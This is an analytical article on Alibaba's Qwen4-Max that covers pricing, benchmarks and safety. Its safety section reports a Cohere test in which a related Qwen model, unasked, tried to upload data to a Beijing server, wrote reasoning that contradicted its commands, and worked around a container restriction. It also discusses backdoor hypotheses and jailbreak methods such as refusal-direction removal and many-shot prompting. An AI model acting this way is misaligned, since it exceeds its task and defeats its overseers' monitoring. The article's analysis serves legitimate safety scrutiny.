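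The ratio of yuan to dollar prices is higher for Qwen4-Max. *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that the lowest price for cached input in China is 0.5 yuan. The equivalent price abroad is $0.075, so the ratio is 6.67 yuan to the dollar. If the same ratio applies to ordinary input and output, they cost 10 and 30 yuan. In that case, the yuan prices fell by a sixth, while the dollar prices fell by a quarter. Adjusting the dollar result of 37.7 per cent for the rise in the ratio from 6 to 6.67 gives 41.9 per cent, a fall of 58 per cent.

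Customers in China therefore got the smaller cut, but they had started from a lower price. 一水 converts $1.50 into about 10.1 yuan, an exchange rate of roughly 6.73. At that rate, August's price of 12 yuan was worth $1.78, while foreign customers paid $2. The discount for buying in China has now almost disappeared.

### Live Delivery

Alibaba built Qwen4-Max for jobs that can take hours, so a user may wait a long time before finding out that the model misunderstood the instructions. Alibaba tries to address this with Live Delivery, in which the model first hands over a simple working version and then extends it in stages. The user can try each version and change the direction of the project while the model is still working.

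Alibaba's example is a website for teaching physics. According to 凤凰网, the model delivered 14 usable versions, the last of which had 3D animations, interactive experiments and detailed explanations of the principles. A teacher could have asked for a different topic or a simpler layout after the first version instead of the fourteenth.

凤凰网 describes the feature as part of the model itself, while Deutscher attributes it to an extension, Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin. Alibaba has released the plugin as open source, but not the model. Both accounts may be right if Alibaba trained the model to work in versions and the plugin lets coding tools display them.

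Working this way can cost more. Suppose a finished site has 28,000 tokens of code and grows by 2,000 tokens with each version. If the model adds only the new part each time, it writes 28,000 tokens in total, which costs about 13 cents. If it rewrites the whole site for every version, it writes 210,000 tokens, which costs 95 cents. A good coding agent would mostly make small edits, so the real cost is probably much closer to 13 cents.

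Building the site in versions may also lower its quality, because some early decisions, such as how the site stores its data, are hard to undo by version ten. Human programmers have the same problem, and many still prefer to work in small steps. Alibaba did not compare the results, time and number of tokens with those from having the model build the same site in one go. It is also unclear who decided that all 14 versions were usable.

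### Machining and office work

Alibaba also presented a series of long tasks from industry and science. It chose the examples and supplied the results, and 凤凰网 and 杨 do not name anyone outside the company who checked them. Even if every number is right, some examples would prove much more than others.

One example comes from car manufacturing, where Qwen4-Max helped plan a production line, design parts and check how to machine them. Machining a part on a computer-controlled tool requires a program that sets which cutter to use, where it moves and how fast. According to Alibaba, the human work needed to program one part fell by 95 per cent, from about 475 minutes to 24.

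That would cut a full working day to less than half an hour, but the figures cover only human time, not how long the model ran or what it cost. A factory would also need to know whether the finished parts were within tolerance, because a bad program can ruin a part or break the tool, and repairs would quickly cancel out the time saved. 凤凰网 mentions verification as one stage of the process but doesn't say whether it was done on a real machine or in a simulation.

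Engineers already have software that generates much of a machining program automatically. The saving is remarkable if the 475 minutes are for an engineer using good software of this kind, but if the engineer was programming largely by hand, ordinary software might have provided a good part of it. It would also help to know how many parts the trial included, since a result for one simple bracket is weak evidence about an engine block.

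The financial example comes with even less evidence. For investment research, the model can use 90 specialist tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and it produces Excel workings and a PowerPoint report. The number of tools doesn't show whether the figures in the spreadsheet were right, and one wrong figure can spoil an analyst's whole report. 杨 also lists legal due diligence and support for doctors treating critically ill patients as examples, but gives no results for either.

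### A model working on its own systems

Qwen4-Max also improved some of the systems that Alibaba uses to run it. It cut 10 per cent from the cost of using a model to label large numbers of examples, and it made the search for the best way to redistribute jobs among processors more than 14 times as fast.

The second result should be easy to check, because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same problem and see whether both find the same best solution. They probably did this, since reporting a speed would make little sense otherwise.

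The factor of 14 may reflect a slow starting point, as with the attention kernel that Qwen3.7-Max sped up in May. 凤凰网 does not describe the program that Alibaba started from. An improvement of that size would be a serious achievement over a specialist commercial program, but useful and fairly routine over an unoptimised in-house script. The 10 per cent saving is less striking but may be more valuable if Alibaba labels data on a large scale.

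### The search for a coolant

The coolant project is the only scientific example in which 凤凰网 reports a physical product, a new coolant material. Qwen4 ran for 48 hours without human direction, started from 2.7 million candidate molecules and went through four rounds of designing, synthesising and testing.

The model screened 2.7 million molecules in 48 hours, or about 16 a second, which is too fast for it to have reasoned about each one in text. It presumably ran a program that estimated their properties and looked closely only at the best ones. Chemists have screened large collections by computer for decades, but it is new for a model to run the whole project, including deciding what to make next after each test.

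Four rounds in 48 hours also average only 12 hours each, which is very quick for making and testing a chemical. Either the laboratory was highly automated or the 48 hours cover only the model's share of the work. People may have done the chemistry in between, in which case "without human direction" would apply only to the decisions.

Making the substance shows that the molecule is stable enough to exist and that the proposed route to it works, which isn't true of many computer-designed molecules. To judge whether it is a good coolant, a buyer would also need to know how much heat it carries, how easily it flows, whether it burns or corrodes metal, and what it costs to produce. 凤凰网 reports none of these properties and doesn't compare the substance with a coolant already on sale. It would also help to know which molecules a standard screening program would have picked from the same 2.7 million.

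### The Alzheimer's target

In the other scientific example, the model looked for a molecule that binds to a key target in Alzheimer's disease. A drug target is usually a protein in the body, and the drug attaches to it and changes what it does. Starting from a known molecule, Qwen4 made 454 tool calls and completed 3,239 computed evaluations. The best molecule had a "nominal" binding affinity about 3.6 times that of the starting one.

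The word "nominal" matters because the binding affinity, which is how tightly a molecule holds on to its target, appears to come from a calculation. 凤凰网 does not mention a laboratory measurement.

Chemists often express affinity as an energy. A factor of 3.6 corresponds to about 0.8 kilocalories per mole at room temperature (RT ln 3.6, where R is the gas constant and T the temperature). Even good methods for calculating binding energies are typically off by around 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is about the size of the whole improvement, and the quick methods that suit thousands of evaluations tend to be worse.

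Picking the best of thousands of results makes this problem worse. Some molecules will score well because they bind well, and others because the calculation erred in their favour. Molecules with favourable errors are overrepresented at the top of the list, so the top molecule's true affinity is probably lower than its calculated value. That molecule could even bind no better than the starting one.

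Even a real 3.6-fold improvement would be modest, because drug developers often need to improve a first candidate a hundredfold or more. They also have to check whether it is toxic, whether the body breaks it down too quickly and, for Alzheimer's, whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. A fair test of the model's contribution would give an ordinary optimisation program the same starting molecule and the same 3,239 evaluations. A laboratory could then make the best molecule from each, along with the original, and measure how tightly each binds.

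## Independent tests after the release

Artificial Analysis had results out on launch day. Qwen4-Max scored 43 on the company's Intelligence Index, nine points more than Qwen3.8-Max, at about a third of the cost per task, 一水 reports. The best models were still far ahead:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
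| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | – |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's score. The costs of the American models date from 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index.

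Qwen4-Max costs 11 per cent less per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro but well over twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 12 points higher. Sol presumably uses far fewer tokens per task.

### Where the saving came from

一水 points out that Qwen4-Max also wrote less than its predecessor, with about 105,000 output tokens per task compared with 171,000. At list prices, its output cost 47 cents per task, down from $1.03. Output therefore accounts for only about 55 cents of the $6.75 saved on each task, and input accounts for the rest.

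Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* shows that the older model processed 14.6 billion input tokens during the tests and generated 151 million, a ratio of about 97 to 1. Input therefore matters a great deal to the cost, and most of it is an agent's own history being processed again. The input cost fell by 69 per cent with Qwen4-Max, close to Alibaba's 70 per cent cut in the cached price. Uncached input got only 25 per cent cheaper, so Qwen4-Max probably also processed less input or made better use of the cache.

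Using fewer output tokens should also save time. Qwen3.8-Max took 43 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12 minutes for similar models. At the same 66 tokens a second, generating 105,000 tokens would take about 27 minutes.

Vals AI, another testing company, found a similar pattern. It ranked Qwen4-Max eleventh on its index, the highest place there for a Chinese model, according to TecStudio. The model scored 63.2 per cent, with a latency of about 65 minutes. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists the predecessor at 56.5 per cent and 213 minutes. Vals may have revised its index since then, but a small revision would not explain such a large drop in latency.

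The $3.27 applies to only one level of reasoning effort. Some users reasonably complain that a single result does not show how the model's quality changes with cost. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, for ten times the money. At a lower setting, Qwen4-Max may be much better value, or its quality may be much worse.

### What goes into the index

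Version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the details:

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work through office projects with many source files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate jobs across business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
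| GDP.pdf | Answer a question about a long document | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete jobs on the command line | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research work on the command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
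| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Agent tasks make up 60 per cent of the index's weight, so it should suit a model that Alibaba built for agent work. However, the tests are mostly text in English, so skill with video or Chinese hardly counts.

The grading is strict. On FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails any check that would make a maintainer reject it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a task passes only if all of its tests pass. A model that mostly completes most tasks can therefore score badly, which is reasonable if someone has to fix the rest by hand.

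Several of the heavily weighted tests have few tasks. A rough calculation from the task counts puts the index's sampling error at around 1.5 points for a model at this level. Kimi's three-point lead could therefore be partly due to chance, but the nine-point gain over Qwen3.8-Max is almost certainly too large for chance to explain.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 may explain most of Kimi's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent in Artificial Analysis's test, and Alibaba reports 48.5 for Qwen4-Max. If Artificial Analysis got the same result for Qwen4-Max, the test accounts for nearly two of the three points. Kimi's score matches the 67.2 that Alibaba's charts give for "Kimi K3.1", so the charts probably refer to the Pro version that Bloomberg named.

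### Knowing, guessing and declining

AA-Omniscience measures factual accuracy and hallucination, meaning wrong answers that a model gives instead of admitting it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis publishes a combined score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. A score of zero means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. In the Intelligence Index, accuracy counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent.

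The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8-Max had an accuracy of about 31 per cent and that its hallucination rate had risen from 23 per cent to 40. If accuracy was the same for both models, 100 questions would have gone roughly like this:

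| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31 | 16 | 53 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 31 | 28 | 41 | 3 |

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the model declined more than half of the questions, which is consistent with the 53 refusals. Its successor had no more factual knowledge but guessed more often, so the older model would have been better for checking facts.

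Qwen4-Max's total of 43 is very little evidence of whether Alibaba fixed the rise in hallucinations, because bringing the rate back down from 40 per cent to 23 would add less than one point to the index. A model that declined every question would earn all five points for avoiding hallucination, though none for accuracy. For anyone considering Qwen4-Max for research, the separate accuracy and hallucination rates are more useful than the overall score.

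### Rankings by vote

Qwen4-Max did better in Arena's web development ranking, where it came sixth with 1,750 points, just behind GPT-6 Astra. Arena finds the ratings that best fit all its visitors' blind votes. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50 per cent. Qwen4-Max would beat the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, rated 1,691, about 58 per cent of the time, so voters would still prefer the older model's page in two comparisons out of five.

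Qwen3.8-Max entered this ranking in fourth place in August with 1,667 points, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and led it after the September update. By November, a rating 59 points higher than that August score was only enough for sixth place.

Arena ranked Qwen4-Max fourteenth among agents. Voters can judge a web page in a minute or two, but they may miss an agent's mistake if it is in a file they never open.

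DesignArena, another voting site, ranked the model fourth for presentations and fifth for spreadsheets. Its spreadsheet rating was 379 points above that of Qwen3.7-Max, which was two releases older. On the same scale, a gap of that size means winning about 90 per cent of comparisons.

Votes also reflect taste. 一水 describes a user who preferred Qwen4-Max's animation of a pelican on a bicycle to Gemini 4 Hydrogen's. Hydrogen's had more detail, including a scarf and a basket, but Qwen's pelican seemed more relaxed. Another user asked for a pelican delivering food in the rain and liked Claude Opus 5.5's version best, and commenters disagreed about that too. These preferences are reasonable, but the index does not measure them.

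Arena's voters directly reward web design, one of Qwen4-Max's best skills, and don't see what a page cost to make. The index gives more weight to long jobs with a definite right result. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the model's sixth place on Arena and its 43 on the index.

一水's collection includes two more useful comparisons. One user who built a miniature seaside scene found the release better at 3D scenes than the preview, with fewer gaps between small parts. Another had Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5 rebuild a scene from *Toy Story* out of 3D blocks, and Qwen's version cost about an eleventh as much. Qwen's output price is about a quarter of Opus's, so it must also have used far fewer tokens, perhaps a little over a third as many. Each comparison is a single test by someone who chose to post it.

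### Did Artificial Analysis move the goalposts?

Some users distrust the index, alleging that Artificial Analysis changes it within days of a Chinese model getting near the top. GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)*, an automated digest of user comments, quotes one person who finds the timing "quite suspicious" and another who calls the index "all but useless".

The complaint is based on a real incident. On 6 August, 华尔街见闻 reported in *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一* that Qwen3.8-Max had taken first place on the Agentic Index, a separate ranking for agent tasks, with 55.4 points. One user saw it leading Claude Opus by 0.1 points, then returned to the page and found it 0.8 points behind, at 58.4 to 59.2.

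That same day, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the models that grade answers and adopted a newer version of a banking test. It said that scores had risen slightly and that overall rankings were largely unchanged. The update probably caused the switch the user saw, with Qwen gaining 3.0 points and Opus 3.9. But a lead of 0.1 was too small to be meaningful, and almost any change in the grading could have reversed it.

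Larger changes followed:

| Date (2026) | Version | Main changes | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 4.2 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond | 40%, up from 20% |
| September | 4.3 | Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, added AutomationBench-AA | 45% |
| 27 October | 5 | Added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 60% |

The private share is the part of the index where Artificial Analysis or its partners keep the questions or answers secret. The company's stated reason for raising it is that developers can game public tests. A developer can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text collected from the internet, which raises the model's score without improving its ability. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had been planning version 5 for months and had "deliberately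 held back updates" during recent launches to keep the index stable.

Version 5 put the Chinese models further behind the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind to 12. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 and the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max 40, a gap of 13 points. In version 5, Astra has 57 and the hosted Qwen3.8-Max has 34, a gap of 23. The new version also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which only Claude Opus 5 had beaten Qwen3.8-Max in August, The Decoder reports.

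Still, the timing is weak evidence of bias, because Chinese companies release strong models so often that almost any update will follow one. Version 4.2 came two days after Alibaba's September update, but also within days of GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Qwen4-Max came out nearly three weeks after version 5, so it cannot have prompted that version.

There were also good reasons to make the index harder. In August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are many times larger. Either the small model was extraordinarily good or the tests were poor at distinguishing between models.

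Secrecy does not fully explain the wider gap. Artificial Analysis says open models fell furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 68, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34 and Astra 63. Neither test is private. Kimi may be weaker at science and expert knowledge, which the old index tested less severely. But Kimi leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis added in September and kept in version 5 at the same weight. The company probably would not have done this if it were trying to hold Chinese models down.

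A good check for gaming is already possible because Artificial Analysis has both a private set of factual questions and a smaller public one, which it calibrated to give consistent results. A model that does clearly better on the public questions has probably trained on them. If Chinese models showed this pattern and American ones didn't, the company's case would be much stronger. If neither group did, gaming would be a poor explanation for the drop, at least on factual questions.

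To measure how much the changes lowered each model's score, Artificial Analysis could run the retired tests on current models and publish the old and new scores side by side. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra would make a good pair, since both scored 42 on version 4.3. If GLM's score fell much further than Terra's, that would show that the new selection favours Terra, but not why. Dated records of when the company chose the tests and weights would help most in judging its motive. Outsiders cannot inspect private questions for mistakes or bias, so they have to rely more on the company, which some users now trust less.

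### Can the model use a million tokens?

Current models easily find a single sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Harder tests hide several items or, like MRCR, use passages that resemble each other.

Asking for several items exposes errors that a search for one item can miss. If a model finds any one clause 93 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds all of 20 clauses only 23 per cent of the time. A lawyer who needs every contract with a certain clause therefore needs a success rate well above 93 per cent on each.

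Reasoning across documents is even harder, because the model has to find the relevant passages and combine them. AA-LCR tests this with sets of documents totalling around 100,000 tokens. A question might require a figure from one report and a definition from another, so a model can retrieve both correctly and still get the answer wrong.

GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 questions about professional documents. Models answer without tools, using evidence that may be in the text, a table, a chart or a footnote. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for marking the answers, nearly 13 per question, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2 per cent. A model would get about the same score if it met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. To pass 90 per cent of the questions, it would have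 to meet each criterion more than 99 per cent of the time.

The documents are long by office standards, but each would fill only a small part of Qwen4-Max's context window. Together they have 4,592 pages, or about 46 each. At 500 words a page, an average document is around 31,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of the window. Charts and page images could raise the figure, but even three times as many tokens would fill only about a tenth of the window.

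Long-document tests also count for less in the index now. GDP.pdf and AA-LCR together made up 15 per cent of version 4.3, while version 5 omits AA-LCR and gives GDP.pdf a weight of 5 per cent. Artificial Analysis also runs a medical long-context test, but doesn't include it in the index.

The agent tests do involve long inputs, though less directly. The index includes roughly 1,750 agent runs, counting repeats, and nearly all of Qwen3.8-Max's 14.6 billion input tokens must have gone into them. That is about 8 million per run, equivalent to 80 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens. A model that lost track of such a history would do badly, but an agent can often recover by reopening a file, which a model answering in one go cannot do.

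Qwen3.8-Max was much better than Qwen3.7-Max at agent work, but long inputs do not appear to have been a particular strength. It beat Qwen3.7-Max on MRCR in Alibaba's own test, but according to The Decoder it scored 2 points lower on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across documents.

The clearest evidence on long-context performance still comes from Flash-Next, the small model with Qwen4-Max's architecture, which lost most of its accuracy on MRCR between a quarter of the window and the full window. Qwen4-Max may do better, but neither the Intelligence Index nor Arena's votes measure that. Qwen4-Max accepts up to a million tokens, but no independent score here shows how much of that window it can use well.

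A customer could test this cheaply on their own files by writing 100 questions with known answers, asking them with only the relevant documents in the prompt, and then asking them again with 950,000 tokens loaded. The difference in accuracy would be the loss due to length. With the one-hour cache, the first long request costs $2.85 for input and each later one about 7 cents, so all 100 cost about $10, plus the output. Repeating the long test with the documents in a different order would show whether the model overlooks things in the middle, and caching the new order would cost another $2.85.

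## Safety: an October incident and the measures announced in November

On 26 October 2026, about two weeks before the preview of Qwen4-Max opened, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a report on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the small open model with Qwen4-Max's architecture. According to the report, the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, although nobody had asked it to. Three weeks later, Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max along with safety measures meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks or weapons, which is a different problem from a model acting on its own.

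### The attempted upload

Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule to detect a technique attackers often use, which is to make a computer download a script with curl, a common command-line tool for transferring files, and then run it.

Instead, Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings, according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). It then tried to send a short test string to a bucket (a named storage area) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection. The request could have gone through on a developer's laptop.

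The upload contained only placeholder text. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload did not include the list of files or the network settings.

Just before the upload, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, according to a report in The Register cited in Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). This looks more like confusion than deception, but someone who relied on the reasoning to monitor the agent would still have expected it to run no commands.

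Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. It calculated that there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service whose agents take 10 million steps in that time. The rate is very uncertain because the behaviour is so rare. If it comes from a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high. It would also vary with the work, since an agent that books meetings has less reason to use curl than one that writes security rules.

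When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. The prompt therefore does not trigger the upload every time, but a single repeat would probably miss a behaviour that appears once in 100 calls, let alone once in 100,000.

### Cohere's follow-up tests

Cohere looked for the trigger using a technique called prefilling. It gave the model the beginning of the model's own earlier output and an unfinished command, and had it write the rest, hundreds of times at each step. In 23 to 36 per cent of the completions, the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254, where servers on the big American clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials, though the sandbox contained none. Ordinary cloud software uses the same address, so the model must have seen it many times in harmless code.

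Cohere then added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk:

| Share of completions with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | 4% | 92% |
| A host on Cohere's watchlist | 0.5% | 23% |

The jump from 4 to 92 per cent is not suspicious, because the command after "save this download" needs a web address, and a model that is good at writing commands will supply one. Most of the 46-fold rise in the watchlist figure has the same cause. Assuming that the watchlist hosts appeared in those web addresses, their share of the addresses doubled, from about an eighth before the change to a quarter after it, and that smaller increase is still worth explaining.

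An Alibaba file proxy was the most common of these hosts, but Cornelißen reports that the 64 addresses the model generated also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders.

These tests show what the model tends to write after someone else has started a network command, but they cannot show how often it starts one itself. Critics accused Cohere of steering the model. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without any prefilling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

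Another test got less attention but may matter more. The model tried to create a RAM disk, a storage area in the machine's memory, which requires administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to make itself the administrator of a private area. This does not normally give it control of the rest of the machine, but working around a restriction is undesirable in an agent, regardless of how it answers questions about the Chinese government.

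### Backdoor or leftover

Cohere says it cannot tell whether someone built the behaviour into the model deliberately or whether it is left over from training. Most researchers who commented favoured the second explanation for several reasons.

An agent learns by working in thousands of simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulations stored their files on Alibaba Cloud, the model may have learned that uploading files to a bucket there is a normal part of a job, and may occasionally do the same elsewhere. The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether anyone would suspect a future Cohere model of spying if it produced code pointing to Cohere's training systems.

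The task may also have prompted the command. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, noted that the assignment was about curl and that the model then, in a rare instance, used curl. Others who work in security suggested that the model was creating harmless traffic to see what its rule would have to detect. The task explains the command only partly, because the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by the running of a script, and the model attempted an upload.

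The bucket is another weak point in the spying theory. When Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, queried the address, Alibaba Cloud returned an error indicating that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed when Cohere ran its test, but if it did not, nobody was collecting anything there. A missing bucket still poses some risk, because cloud services generally let customers claim unused names. Whoever registered this one could receive whatever the model sent to it.

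Cohere later released a record of the incident and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that one sceptic who studied the records found strong evidence that Qwen makes up suspicious web addresses, but no sign of a planted backdoor or deliberate concealment. Cornelißen notes that the record stops before the result of the upload command, and that the script only has the model continue a text from just before the web address instead of running the task from the beginning.

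A leftover from training is therefore the better explanation, but a deliberate backdoor remains possible, because it could also activate rarely and developers could test it with placeholder text. Only Alibaba can examine the training environments, which would be necessary to settle the question.

Alibaba does not seem to have answered questions about the incident. It was not immediately available for comment when the story broke, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and it did not reply to questions from VentureBeat or The Register. On 15 November, the day before Qwen4-Max came out, Owen's *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (2026) still described any explanation of the cause as a guess.

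Cohere has a commercial interest because it sells models to businesses and governments under the label "sovereign AI", and free Chinese models compete with them. In its report, Cohere advertises its own models and asks governments that restrict Chinese AI to clarify whether the rules cover models that officials run on their own machines. The report appeared a week after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

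None of this makes Cohere's logs false, but Cohere's failure to publish a comparison with other models is harder to excuse as a result. It could easily have run the same test on its own models. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that those models had also picked up strange habits in training and got "really creative" when trying to break out of their sandboxes. Without a comparison, readers cannot tell whether the fault Cohere found is specific to Qwen or common to agents generally.

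### The measures for Qwen4-Max

Stan reports that Alibaba announced two kinds of safety measures with Qwen4-Max. For cybersecurity, the company kept training data about defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data that would make the model better at attacks. It also added safety training to reduce the risk that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

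Stan places these changes after the scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. They can hardly be a response to Cohere's report, because the preview opened only 16 days after it. That was too late to change the pretraining text, since pretraining a model of this size takes weeks or months. The changes also do not address what Cohere found. The upload did not result from a user requesting an attack or asking about weapons, so a model that refused every such request could still send a test string to Beijing. Cleaning up the training environments would be the most relevant fix, but Alibaba's announced measures do not include it.

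### Removing knowledge and training refusals

In filtering, the developer uses a program to find and remove dangerous documents from the collected text before training, so the model never learns from them. Refusal training changes how the model responds to harmful requests. The developer shows it such requests with polite refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it refuses similar requests by itself. The dangerous information remains in the model, and a user who gets around the refusal can reach it.

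In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models also showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but they could use the dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

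This limit matters for Qwen4-Max because a user could fit several textbooks into its million-token window, and the model can search the web on Token Plan. Filtering still helps against people who don't know what to look for, since they would have to find the right material first.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models, including several from the Qwen family, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found that each model's refusals depended largely on one pattern in the residual stream, which links the layers. When they removed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before. Removing the pattern requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot do it to Qwen4-Max.

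A long context window creates another way to bypass a model's safeguards, one that does not require access to the weights. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and then asked a real one. The more examples they included, the more often the model complied. At 200 tokens per exchange, a million-token window has room for about 5,000. The models in that study are old, and developers have had two years to build defences, but a safety test of Qwen4-Max that used only short prompts would miss this problem.

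### Why attack skills are hard to filter out

Filtering suits biology better than computer security. Most biologists can do their work without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a programmer fixing a flaw has to recognise it and understand how someone could exploit it, which is much of what an attacker needs. Cohere's test task is an example, because nobody can write a rule against malicious downloads without knowing what one looks like.

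Alibaba therefore had to separate closely related material, and it did not specify in its public description where it drew the line or which stage of training the filter covers. "Data aimed at boosting attack skills", in Stan's words, could mean articles and code from the internet or special exercises in which an agent practises breaking into a system. If Alibaba removed only the exercises, the model will still have been trained on a lot of material about attacks during pretraining.

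Even a very good filter misses some text in a dataset this large. Suppose Alibaba pretrained Qwen4-Max on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-Max, and one token in 10,000 comes from text about attacks. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those tokens would still miss 36 million, or about 270 books of 100,000 words each.

Good general programming skill may also fill in some of what is missing. A model that can read a large codebase, run programs and learn from failed attempts can look for weaknesses without having read a manual on the subject. Testing the finished model is the only way to find out how much attacking skill remains.

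### What Alibaba has published

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (Radar Digital, 2026) repeats two results that Alibaba gave Reuters. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7 per cent on a test of writing secure code, up from 8 per cent for its predecessor. Alibaba also found no evidence in its own evaluations that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Reuters had not independently verified either result.

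The secure-code score has nearly doubled, but only to 14.7 per cent. Such tests often require a program that both works and is safe, so some of the failures may be ordinary bugs. The score measures accidental flaws in code that the model writes for honest users. It does not cover weapons or whether the model will help an attacker, so it supports neither of the measures that Alibaba announced. Alibaba sells the model mainly as a programmer, and the low score is a reason to have someone review its code before using it.

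The claim about dangerous tasks is more relevant, but it is hard to evaluate because Radar Digital's account does not give the tests, the comparison or the threshold. Finding "no evidence" is reassuring if specialists spent weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model, but much less so if Alibaba asked it a list of questions and counted the refusals. The meaning of "significantly" depends on the comparison, since a user with Qwen4-Max may have only a small advantage over one with Qwen3.8-Max and a search engine, but a large one over somebody without AI.

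Developers can publish such details in a system card, which describes how they tested a model, what went wrong and which risks remain. They can also publish a risk framework, which states in advance which test results would make them delay a release or add protections. Radar Digital mentions neither for Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a general policy page that predates the model, lists a "Safety Evaluation Phase" but no results. It describes enforcement through automated checks, human review and user reports, and Alibaba can limit or close the accounts of people who break the rules. This is a real additional protection for a hosted model, since the company can see repeated attempts at misuse. The page's detailed list of prohibited uses includes fraud, privacy violations and harm to children. It has no separate entry for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, although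 the general text forbids bypassing security safeguards.

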